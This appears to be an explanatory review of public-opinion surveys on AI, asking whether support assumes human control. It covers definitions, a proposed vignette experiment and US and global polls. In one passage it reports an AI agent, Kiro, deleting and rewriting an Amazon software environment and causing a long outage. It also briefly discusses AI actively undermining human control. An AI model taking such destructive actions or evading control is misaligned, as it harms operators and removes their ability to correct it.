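# Does public optimism about AI assume that humans stay in control?

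## The claim and how to test it

Pollsters and academics have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for over a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. The largest group of questions was about AI in general, and the next largest was about its use in particular fields.

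A respondent can say yes to AI in such a survey without being told who would be in charge. She may picture software that advises a doctor, a system that runs the hospital by itself, or nothing definite, and the survey records the same yes in each case. A question that leaves open whether humans keep control is an *unspecified question*. The omission could matter a good deal because, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Americans are much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use.

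The idea that approval depends on control predates today's chatbots. Scientific American's *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?* summarised two studies by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and linked Americans' wariness of new technology to fear of losing human agency. In the studies, 87% of respondents favoured requiring driverless vehicles to have a human driver available to take over, and 57% would feel better about hiring algorithms if the software only did the first screening and people then interviewed the candidates face to face.

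These figures show that people like a safeguard when a pollster offers it. But they might accept the technology without the safeguard, and may not have thought of it before the pollster mentioned it. In the same studies, about half of respondents said their view of brain implants that improve thinking would not change if the effect could be switched on and off.

### Control, autonomy and loss of control

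*Human control* means people's ability to direct, correct, overrule and shut down an AI system. *Autonomy* is how much the system decides and does without a person's approval. People can still have control over a highly autonomous system. For example, a trading program's owner may be able to switch it off even though it places thousands of orders that nobody approves.

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study of Swiss opinion, distinguishes four levels: a person decides alone, a person decides with AI assistance, the AI system decides but a person can intervene, or the system decides entirely by itself. Specialists use the term *human in the loop* when a person makes or approves each decision, and *human on the loop* when the system decides while a person watches and can step in.

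*Loss of control* means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct it, stop it, or reverse their dependence on it. Official definitions are similar. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is no clear way to regain control, and it includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively giving it up.

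*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive route to loss of control, in which competition and trust in the systems could lead people to delegate important decisions that then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee in practice. A respondent who reads "loss of control" may overlook this route and think only of machines that resist their operators. She might be appalled by that but fairly relaxed about a slow handover in which no system disobeys anyone. An experimenter who wants to describe AI without human control therefore has to decide which of these situations to describe, because respondents may answer differently about each.

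It also matters who is in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "control" means little until one says who has it and at what level. The paper deals separately with individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. In one of its cases, from December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon's control over its own systems failed, but humanity's ability to shut down AI was not at stake.

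Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling any AI system. The broad definition suits their purposes, but it makes survey answers harder to interpret. If someone says she feels in control of her life, we learn little about whether anyone can switch off the system that allocates her city's electricity. An advantage of the narrower meaning, the ability to direct, correct, overrule and shut down an AI system, is that a pollster can describe it in a sentence.

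Existing polls use the word "control" in several of these ways. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that most Americans, and most AI specialists, want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Here the control belongs to the user. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters asked to compare economic disruption with AI falling out of human control leaned towards the economy as the bigger worry. In that question, the control presumably belongs to humanity or its institutions. The same article also discusses workers' control over what they do and produce. A person may want a better way to turn off AI on her phone and have no view on whether a government could stop a system that runs its tax office.

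### Two claims in one

The statement that public optimism about AI assumes human control conflates two claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

*Conditional support* is support that a person would withdraw if humans did not keep control. The *default assumption* is what people picture about control when a question does not mention it. The claim about optimism holds only if people picture human control when they express support, and that control is one reason for their support.

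A person can have either the default assumption of human control or conditional support without the other. Metro passengers may assume that their trains have drivers, learn that they don't, and keep riding. They had the default assumption, but their support was not conditional on it. Another person might welcome AI under firm human control but expect that no such control will exist. Her support is conditional, and she already answers no to the general question. She adds nothing to the optimism that pollsters record, so that optimism cannot fall on her account if people stop assuming that humans stay in control.

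Evidence for conditional support is easier to collect, because researchers can describe different levels of human control and compare people's answers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for example, found in nine countries that support for military AI falls as the systems receive more authority. The default assumption is harder to observe, because it is what people assume about control when nobody has raised the subject.

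Survey research gives reasons to expect some such assumption. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, explains that respondents answer the question they think the interviewer meant. They also apply the ordinary rules of conversation, under which speakers take common knowledge for granted and supply as much information as the listener needs. A respondent who follows these rules could reasonably infer that the pollster would have mentioned it if nobody could stop the AI in question. The grammar of a question may also encourage the assumption. Martin points out that asking for someone's "usual hours of work" presupposes that the person works regular hours. Similarly, "Do you support the use of AI in hospitals?" presupposes that somebody is using it.

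How many people actually draw these inferences is a separate question. In two laboratory studies by Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), respondents who got no help interpreting the questions understood even "household furniture" and "living in a house" quite differently from what the researchers intended. "AI" is surely no clearer. Pollsters can't settle this just by asking people afterwards what they had in mind. Conrad and Schober, in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, found that respondents often fail to notice that their understanding of a term differs from the question writer's. A follow-up question about control might also make people think about it for the first time.

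### The three-version experiment

A cleaner approach would be to describe the same AI development to three randomly chosen groups and ask each group whether it supports the development. Only the information about control would differ:

- Control unspecified: the description leaves out who is in charge. Call the share who support it S.
- Control stated: the description adds that people can direct, correct, overrule and shut down the system, and names the people. Call the share Sc.
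- Control absent: the description adds that nobody can do so. Call the share Sn.

Suppose that a share p of the first group pictures human control and everyone else in that group pictures its absence. Suppose also that people who supply a detail for themselves react to it just as the other groups react when they read it. Support in the first group is then a weighted average of support in the other two:

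S = p·Sc + (1 − p)·Sn

Solving for p gives

p = (S − Sn) / (Sc − Sn)

In a hypothetical example, if support is 70% with human control stated, 15% with it absent and 59% with it unspecified, then p = (59 − 15) / (70 − 15) = 44/55 = 0.8. This would mean that four in five respondents picture human control when it is unspecified.

Now suppose support is still 59% in the first version, but also 59% in the other two. None of that support depends on control. The formula can't be used to calculate p, because it would divide by zero. Support would be 59% whether everyone or nobody pictured humans in control. So a 59% result on an unspecified question, taken alone, is compatible with heavy dependence on control and with none.

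Support falls by S − Sn when the assumption is removed, which is 44 points in the first example. Two versions are enough to measure this fall. The third helps to explain it, because S − Sn also equals p·(Sc − Sn), the share of people who picture humans in control multiplied by the difference that control makes to support. A fall of 44 points could occur because 80% of people picture control and it makes a difference of 55 points, or because everybody pictures it and it makes a difference of 44. If control made a difference of 55 points but only 10% of respondents pictured it, S would be 20.5%, so there would be little optimism to explain.

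*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with this design on a related subject. Respondents imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Some were told that safeguards against painful experiences for the model were in place, some that there were none, and some were told nothing about safeguards. Among US adults, 48.5% supported the project with safeguards, 20.9% without them and 41.6% when given no information, so the formula gives a p of about 0.75. Among AI researchers, the corresponding figures were 56.0%, 21.8% and 53.9%, which give a p of about 0.94.

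These safeguards protect the AI system and have nothing to do with human control, so the numbers can't be applied to human control. The results do show that the design is workable, and that when a question didn't mention the safeguards, people answered more as if they were in place than as if they were absent. The estimate for the public is imprecise because only about 250 to 260 US adults answered each version. Given sampling error alone, p could be anywhere from roughly a half to one.

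### Where the model can mislead

The formula is an illustrative model. Its weakest assumption is that people who picture humans in control are otherwise like everyone else. They may well differ, because liking AI may itself lead people to expect that humans will keep control. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) argue more generally, in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, that when researchers leave a detail unstated, a respondent's worldview or personality can shape both what she believes about that detail and how she answers.

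The formula overstates p, the share of people who assume human control by default, if those people were already friendlier to AI. Suppose half the public are enthusiasts, of whom 90% support AI with human control and 25% support it without. The other half are doubters, whose support is 50% with control and 5% without. Average support is again 70% with control and 15% without. If every enthusiast assumes humans stay in control and no doubter does, the true p is 0.5. Support on the unspecified question will be 47.5%, and the formula will give 0.59.

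Mentioning control can also change what people feel. A respondent who reads that engineers can shut the system down at any time may start to wonder why they would need to. If that worry lowered Sc from 70% to 60% in the first example, p would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, even though nobody's picture of AI had changed. If it lowered Sc to 55%, p would be 1.1, which is impossible, so the error would at least be visible. Earlier questions in the same survey can cause a similar problem. Martin mentions an obscure "monetary control bill" that won more support when the question about it followed questions on inflation, presumably because people inferred that the bill was meant to fight inflation. People who had just answered questions about AI and human extinction would probably not make their usual default assumption when answering the next one.

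Telling respondents that nobody can stop an AI system may also change what else they believe about it. Dafoe and colleagues showed that calling a country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where it is. Respondents may likewise infer that the AI system is unusually powerful or hostile, or that a reckless company built it, and some of the lost support would then be a reaction to those inferences. If losing control would by itself lower support from 59% to 35%, and the other inferences account for the further drop to 15%, then the loss of control explains only 24 of the 44 points lost.

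Dafoe and colleagues tested some remedies. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details, such as who built the system and how accurate it is, fixed beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but other beliefs could still change. Building a chance event into the story helped more, since it gave respondents less reason to infer anything else from the feature being studied. In an AI survey, researchers could say that a lottery decided which of several identical systems got a shutdown mechanism. They can also ask every group about a feature that should be the same in all versions, such as accuracy. If respondents who read about a system without human control also think it is less accurate, the comparison does not isolate the effect of control.

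Even then, the model would not account for respondents who picture nothing about control, and there may be many of them. Average support could also be the same with and without human control if some people withdrew their support when control was removed and just as many others, perhaps because they distrust the humans in charge, became supportive.

### What different kinds of survey can show

To say what share of a country supports AI, a researcher needs a sample that resembles the country. The best way to get such a *representative sample* is *probability sampling*, which means drawing people at random so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online. Researchers can set quotas for age or education, or weight the answers afterwards, but panel members may still differ from other people in ways that matter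 here, such as how much they like technology. Of 112 studies in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used to review public attitudes, 18% had probability samples, 39% made some other adjustment to improve representativeness, and 43% recruited online without any quotas or adjustments.

An opt-in panel is less of a problem in an experiment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers interpret differences between groups as effects of what each group read, plus some random noise. This is true in an opt-in panel as well as in a national sample. A panel may therefore give a fair idea of how much support falls when human control is absent, provided its members react much as other people do, but a poor estimate of how many people support AI to begin with.

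The three-version design is a *vignette experiment*, in which people randomly receive different versions of a short description and then answer the same questions. It is useful because one version can leave out any mention of control, so researchers can test what people assume by default. It can vary only a few things at a time, because each added version needs its own respondents.

In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how each feature affects the choice. One AI system might be more accurate and cheaper but operate without human approval, while another is slower and has a doctor who signs off each decision. From many choices like this, researchers can estimate how much accuracy people would give up to keep the doctor. They learn less about whether people want either system, since a respondent who dislikes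 both may still have to pick one. If every option states who is in control, researchers also cannot learn from the choices who people imagine is in control when nobody tells them.

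## Measuring how optimistic the public is

If public optimism about AI depends on human control, there has to be some optimism in the first place. In the United States there is rather little, at least when pollsters ask about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research website Our World in Data, all of them with probability samples. In every one, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. Four of the five are easy to put side by side:

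| Pollster, 2026 dates and sample | What people judged | Positive | In between | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 22–28, 3,488 adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 4–11, 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more good or more harm | 9% | about half | nearly 40% |
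| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives | 34% | no such answer | 55% |

Ipsos conducted the fifth survey for ABC News and The Washington Post on October 9–13. Of the 2,545 adults surveyed, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

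The share of people who are positive about AI varies from 9% to 34% across these polls, probably largely because only some of them offer a middle answer. Pew and Gallup let people say that the good and the bad are about equal. Quinnipiac doesn't, so people with mixed feelings have to pick a side or give no opinion.

Quinnipiac asked the same question again in a poll released on September 30, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This time 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on October 8, reports another autumn poll, by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC). In that poll, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. Someone who says "too fast" can still be an optimist, because she may expect AI to cure diseases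 but want lawmakers to have time to prepare.

Low support on questions like these limits how large a drop the three-version experiment could find. If only 18% support AI when control is unspecified, support can't fall by more than 18 percentage points, even if nobody would accept AI without human control.

Americans may be gloomy about AI partly because many of them already expect humans to lose control, or they may assume that humans will keep control and be gloomy for other reasons, such as jobs. We cannot tell which from answers to general questions about AI.

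### Where Americans are hopeful

Americans sound much more hopeful about AI's impact in some areas than in others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas that AI might affect over the next ten years, seven from a survey in February and March and six from the one in June and July. Medical research and discoveries was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, with 57% expecting a positive impact and 16% a negative one. Government services came next, with 24% positive and 31% negative. Personal privacy and data security came last, with 6% positive and 69% negative.

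Other pollsters have found a similar pattern. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans split almost evenly on whether AI would do more good or more harm in health care (43% to 45%), but most expected more harm in education (27% to 64%). A Pew Research Center survey (2025) found that a majority of the public was open to AI's help with day-to-day tasks, and that people were more open to AI in weather forecasting and drug development than in religion or matchmaking. It is natural to picture a scientist or a doctor in charge of the more popular uses. But those uses also have obvious benefits and intrude little on private life, so their popularity is only weak evidence that people assume humans will stay in control. Even in medicine, though, most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted a human to read scans alongside the AI.

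Americans are also somewhat less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* reports that in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. When asked about the impact on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

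Personal use of AI has risen alongside expectations of harm. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows personal use growing even faster, with the share who never used AI for personal activities falling from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

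How much people use AI is a poor measure of their optimism about AI as a whole. A person can find a chatbot handy and still dread what the technology will do to her profession. She also decides when to open and close the chatbot, so her use of it may not indicate how she would feel about a system she couldn't switch off. Frequent users do have a better opinion of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users were positive about AI's impact on the country and 29% were negative, compared with 9% and 54% of non-users. This may be because experience with AI makes people more hopeful, or because hopeful people use it more.

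People give the most favorable answers when asked whether they support AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, in which 61% supported research involving AI and 19% did not. In the same survey, 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, while 26% thought it would be very or extremely beneficial. Fewer respondents, 47%, supported federal funding for the research.

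The public could accurately be described as supportive of AI or as alarmed by it, and many people are both. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of respondents were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must have been both excited and concerned.

### Other countries

The American mood differs from that in much of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the polling company's fifth annual study, covers 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely than others to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to be excited about products and services that use it. Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. Overall, about as many people say AI excites them as say it makes them nervous, and Ipsos notes that they are often the same people. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and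 global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans call AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

The claim that optimism assumes human control therefore matters most outside the United States, because people in Asia and Latin America have more optimism that could depend on control. Americans may be less optimistic for reasons other than worry about control, since countries also differ in how people expect AI to affect their economy and how much they trust companies and the government.

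Familiarity with AI does not explain the difference in any simple way. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports on a Gallup study which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, however, Annenberg found that heavy users are less fearful. Both findings can be true, because the AI users and the worried people in rich countries may be different people.

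The choice of question matters abroad too. Ipsos ran another survey, in 21 countries, for Google. The release, Ipsos (2026), emphasises that people are excited about a wide variety of uses and prefer advancing fields through AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google sells AI products, so its choice of topics deserves some caution. But as in the American results, people respond well to particular uses.

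### How opinion has moved

Americans were more hopeful about AI in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 US adults that June. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. Zhang and Dafoe also cited a 2018 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% expected AI to have a mostly or very positive impact on how people work and live over the next ten years. The other 23% expected a negative impact, so the survey apparently offered no neutral option. That would have raised the positive share, but it could hardly explain the whole gap between that 77% and Annenberg's 18% now.

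Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Other trends suggest that support began to fall later. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 new American respondents every day since April 18, 2024. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones converts the ratings to a scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the 30 days ending May 31, 2026. Jones estimates that support rose until April 18, 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by roughly one point a year.

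The respondents come from Prolific, an opt-in platform, and only about 5% of them were 65 or older, so their level of support may differ from the country's. The change over time is more informative. Even at the end of the series, the average was about halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree". Jones concludes that rapid AI development has not yet created a desire to pause it, but the survey item cannot show this, because people may support further development and still want it to pause or slow down for a time. When Quinnipiac offered several options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

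Several other pollsters also found opinion worsening after the spring of 2025:

- In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, and the share with no opinion fell by 7. On balance, then, most of the new pessimism came from people who previously had no view.
- Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad. By December the split was 41% to 40%.
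- Attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, according to Gallup (2026), especially among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* puts the share who believe AI does more harm than good at nearly four in ten, up from 31% a year earlier.

Pew's flat results since 2023 don't necessarily contradict this, because a person who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer today even if her concern had grown.

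### The warnings and the call for a slowdown

In 2026 there were prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, which act on their own in ways their operators did not intend. In September, leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown. If public support for AI depends on human control, one might expect such news to weaken that support.

General expectations barely changed between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, only a change of nearly 5 points or more would stand out from sampling noise.

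Polls also show no clear change in opinion about the pace of AI. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were "not sure", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%, close to Pew's and lower than YouGov's, but the three pollsters worded their questions differently. For example, Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 75% of the respondents who didn't choose it said "too quickly". Only asking the same question repeatedly could show whether opinion changed.

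There is some evidence on the other side. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September 18–21 poll. People may have come to see the risks as graver without changing their minds about whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. The September Quinnipiac poll also found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's March release has no comparable figure, so it is unclear whether the warnings raised that concern. People worried about survival are also not necessarily worried about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

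Suppose a pollster had found a sharp drop in support after September. It would still have been hard to blame loss of control, because too many other things were changing:

- **Jobs.** In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities had already risen from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.
- **Data centres.** Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between its two 2026 surveys. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Most of the respondents were the same people both times. Jones found that people explaining their views on AI also mentioned water and electricity more and more often.
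- **Party politics.** In Jones's data, Republicans became more supportive of AI than Democrats in December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and Congress. Jones suggests that support for powerful technologies may depend on who holds power. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, so some people may have judged the September call by their opinion of him.

Existing trends are a further problem. At the rate of decline Jones estimated, average support would fall by about half a point in six months even without an incident. A pollster who compared the months before and after a scandal could easily mistake this decline for the scandal's effect.

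The lack of change in Quinnipiac's figures is equally hard to interpret. News about rogue agents may have put some people off while others warmed to AI because they found it useful. Some people may not have heard the news, and others may have discounted it because they distrusted the people speaking; 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac also found in March that 80% of the public was already concerned about AI, so that share had little room to rise. The three-version experiment has the advantage that all the groups answer at the same time, so jobs, data centres and politics affect them equally.

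### What the questions leave open

Almost all of these results come from questions that don't specify whether humans stay in control of AI. Pew asks about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", Annenberg about AI's impact on the US, and Jones about its further development. AP-NORC's question about pace doesn't specify this either.

Some survey wordings may encourage people to picture someone in charge. Examples are Pew's "use", Ipsos's "products and services", which suggests a customer who can stop buying, and Napolitan's "programs like ChatGPT", which will remind many people of a tool that acts only on their instructions. Some of the optimism in these surveys may depend on the wording, but none of the pollsters tested this by varying it.

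A few researchers tell respondents that AI can act without human direction. Before asking about support, Zhang and Dafoe explained that AI can perform tasks or make decisions "without explicit human instructions". Eom and colleagues told respondents that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision" and can replace humans in many tasks. Quinnipiac's March poll described AI as technology that lets computers do things humans typically do, including "making decisions".

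Support still exceeded opposition by 41% to 22% in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, and by 61% to 19% in the survey by Eom and colleagues. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people like AI only because they think it does nothing without a human instruction. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because neither survey's description of AI rules out an owner who can shut the system down. The examples were also mostly reassuring. Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five applications from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis, while Eom and colleagues mentioned apps that recommend music and films, along with self-driving cars and military programmes. Everyone in each survey read about AI acting without direction or supervision, so the results can't be used to tell how many more people would have supported it otherwise.

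Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support was 31% and opposition 27%, a much narrower lead than for AI in general. The description gave more detail about capability, and people may have inferred that such machines would be harder to control, or just that they would take more jobs. More people expected the technology to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (26%), even though supporters outnumbered opponents, so some respondents evidently had mixed feelings.

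Eom and colleagues provide a little evidence about what people believe when nobody describes the controls. They asked whether generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Only 22% agreed that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. Respondents were answering direct questions, though, and may not have these beliefs in mind when they say they support AI research.

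Jones's survey let respondents explain their level of support in one to three sentences, and 5,965 of them did. One 32-year-old man who strongly disagreed with further development warned of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, so he clearly did not assume that humans would stay in control. Others called AI a tool for solving problems, which fits human control better, but they didn't say who would hold that control. Jones has published all the explanations, so another researcher could count how often supporters and opponents mention control unprompted. That count would still miss people who don't mention control because they take it for granted.

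AP-NORC asked about control separately, and about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Some of them must also be among the 35% who thought AI's pace was about right or too slow, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. The two questions don't show whether those people would change their answer about pace if they expected the government to fail.

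## Asking people directly about control

Eight in 10 adults told AP-NORC that the government should ensure AI stays under human control. That answer shows what they want, but not whether they expect to get it. The claim that public optimism assumes humans stay in control needs evidence of both.

### What people want

AP-NORC's respondents rated several possible government priorities for AI. Fortune reported that they rated protecting workers about as highly as human control. Most adults also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Respondents therefore distinguished between priorities, but they could rate as many highly as they liked and didn't have to give up anything to keep control.

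AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 10–11. The institute is an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, and it recruited respondents from opt-in online panels. It asked whether they agreed with three statements about control:

- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch": 86% agreed and 6% disagreed.
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed: 84% agreed and 7% disagreed.
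- Companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them: 82% agreed and 8% disagreed.

The second statement makes two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to deal with it can't answer accurately. The third is closest to conditional support, because it makes control a condition of going ahead. But someone who agrees with it may not want smarter-than-human AI at all, even if a company could control it well.

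A survey for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, separated those two positions. The consultancy Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% thought nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Another 40% thought development should stop until such AI is proven controllable and safe. For superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best humans at almost all thinking tasks, 64% held one of these two views. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34% who might accept superhuman AI if it were proven controllable and safe.

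However, the condition combines safety with control, so we can't tell how many people would accept an AI system that was safe but beyond anyone's control. Respondents had also just read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and that critics warn of "extreme risks". When Bryson Gillette asked about six risks of superhuman AI one by one, 66% of respondents said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it. Similar shares, between 61% and 66%, said the same of the other five risks, which included concentration of power and changes to human values.

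### Choosing between policies

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, which is more demanding than agreeing with a statement. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. In the first two rows below, "guardrails" means mandatory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from "evading human control". The ban on more powerful AI would last until research proved such systems safe.

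| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, or no regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |
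| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% |

The second and third rows together give some evidence of conditional support. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 29% must have preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation, because 66% and 63% add up to 129%, which is 29 points over 100%. These people would let companies build more powerful AI with guardrails and would stop them otherwise. The share could be as high as 63%. But their support depends on a package of measures, and some of them may care about bioweapons and hardly at all about control.

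The data-centre questions are weaker evidence, even though support for a ban fell by 19 percentage points when the alternative included guardrails. The guardrails could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and retraining for workers, but the wording did not include human control. A voter worried about her job could have changed her answer because of the retraining alone.

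People also have local reasons to object to data centres. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters from the same week, found that 78% believed data centres put too much strain on the power grid and 74% believed they use too much local water. While 62% opposed a data centre for AI in their community, 53% opposed one for online searches and video streaming. Most of the opposition therefore seems to have little to do with AI. This makes the large effect of AI guardrails a bit surprising, since none of them would save water or electricity. Some voters may have taken the word "guardrails" as a sign that someone responsible would be in charge, while others may just have liked a compromise.

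Answers depend on the options a poll offers. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, by contrast, only 21% of voters chose a ban over guardrails. The two bans differ, but many people who support a ban would probably accept something milder if it were offered.

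The AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, which offers some reassurance about who answered in the opt-in panel. The wording could still have slanted the results, because YouGov used the same wording.

### What people expect

Most American voters in one survey did not expect humans to control superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such AI if companies built it. A similar share, 58%, opposed companies building it.

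Doubts about control were already present in mid-2023, when the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked 1,099 US adults whether they trusted that an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions of the AI". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and reports an average of 4.84. This looks like a misprint, because the paper gives the same figure for another question and it does not fit the average of the three-question index that includes this item. The index implies an average of about 3.4, which would mean that "no" led "yes" by roughly 20 percentage points. However, someone could trust OpenAI to control today's ChatGPT and still answer "no" because the question covers "all" versions, including "future" ones.

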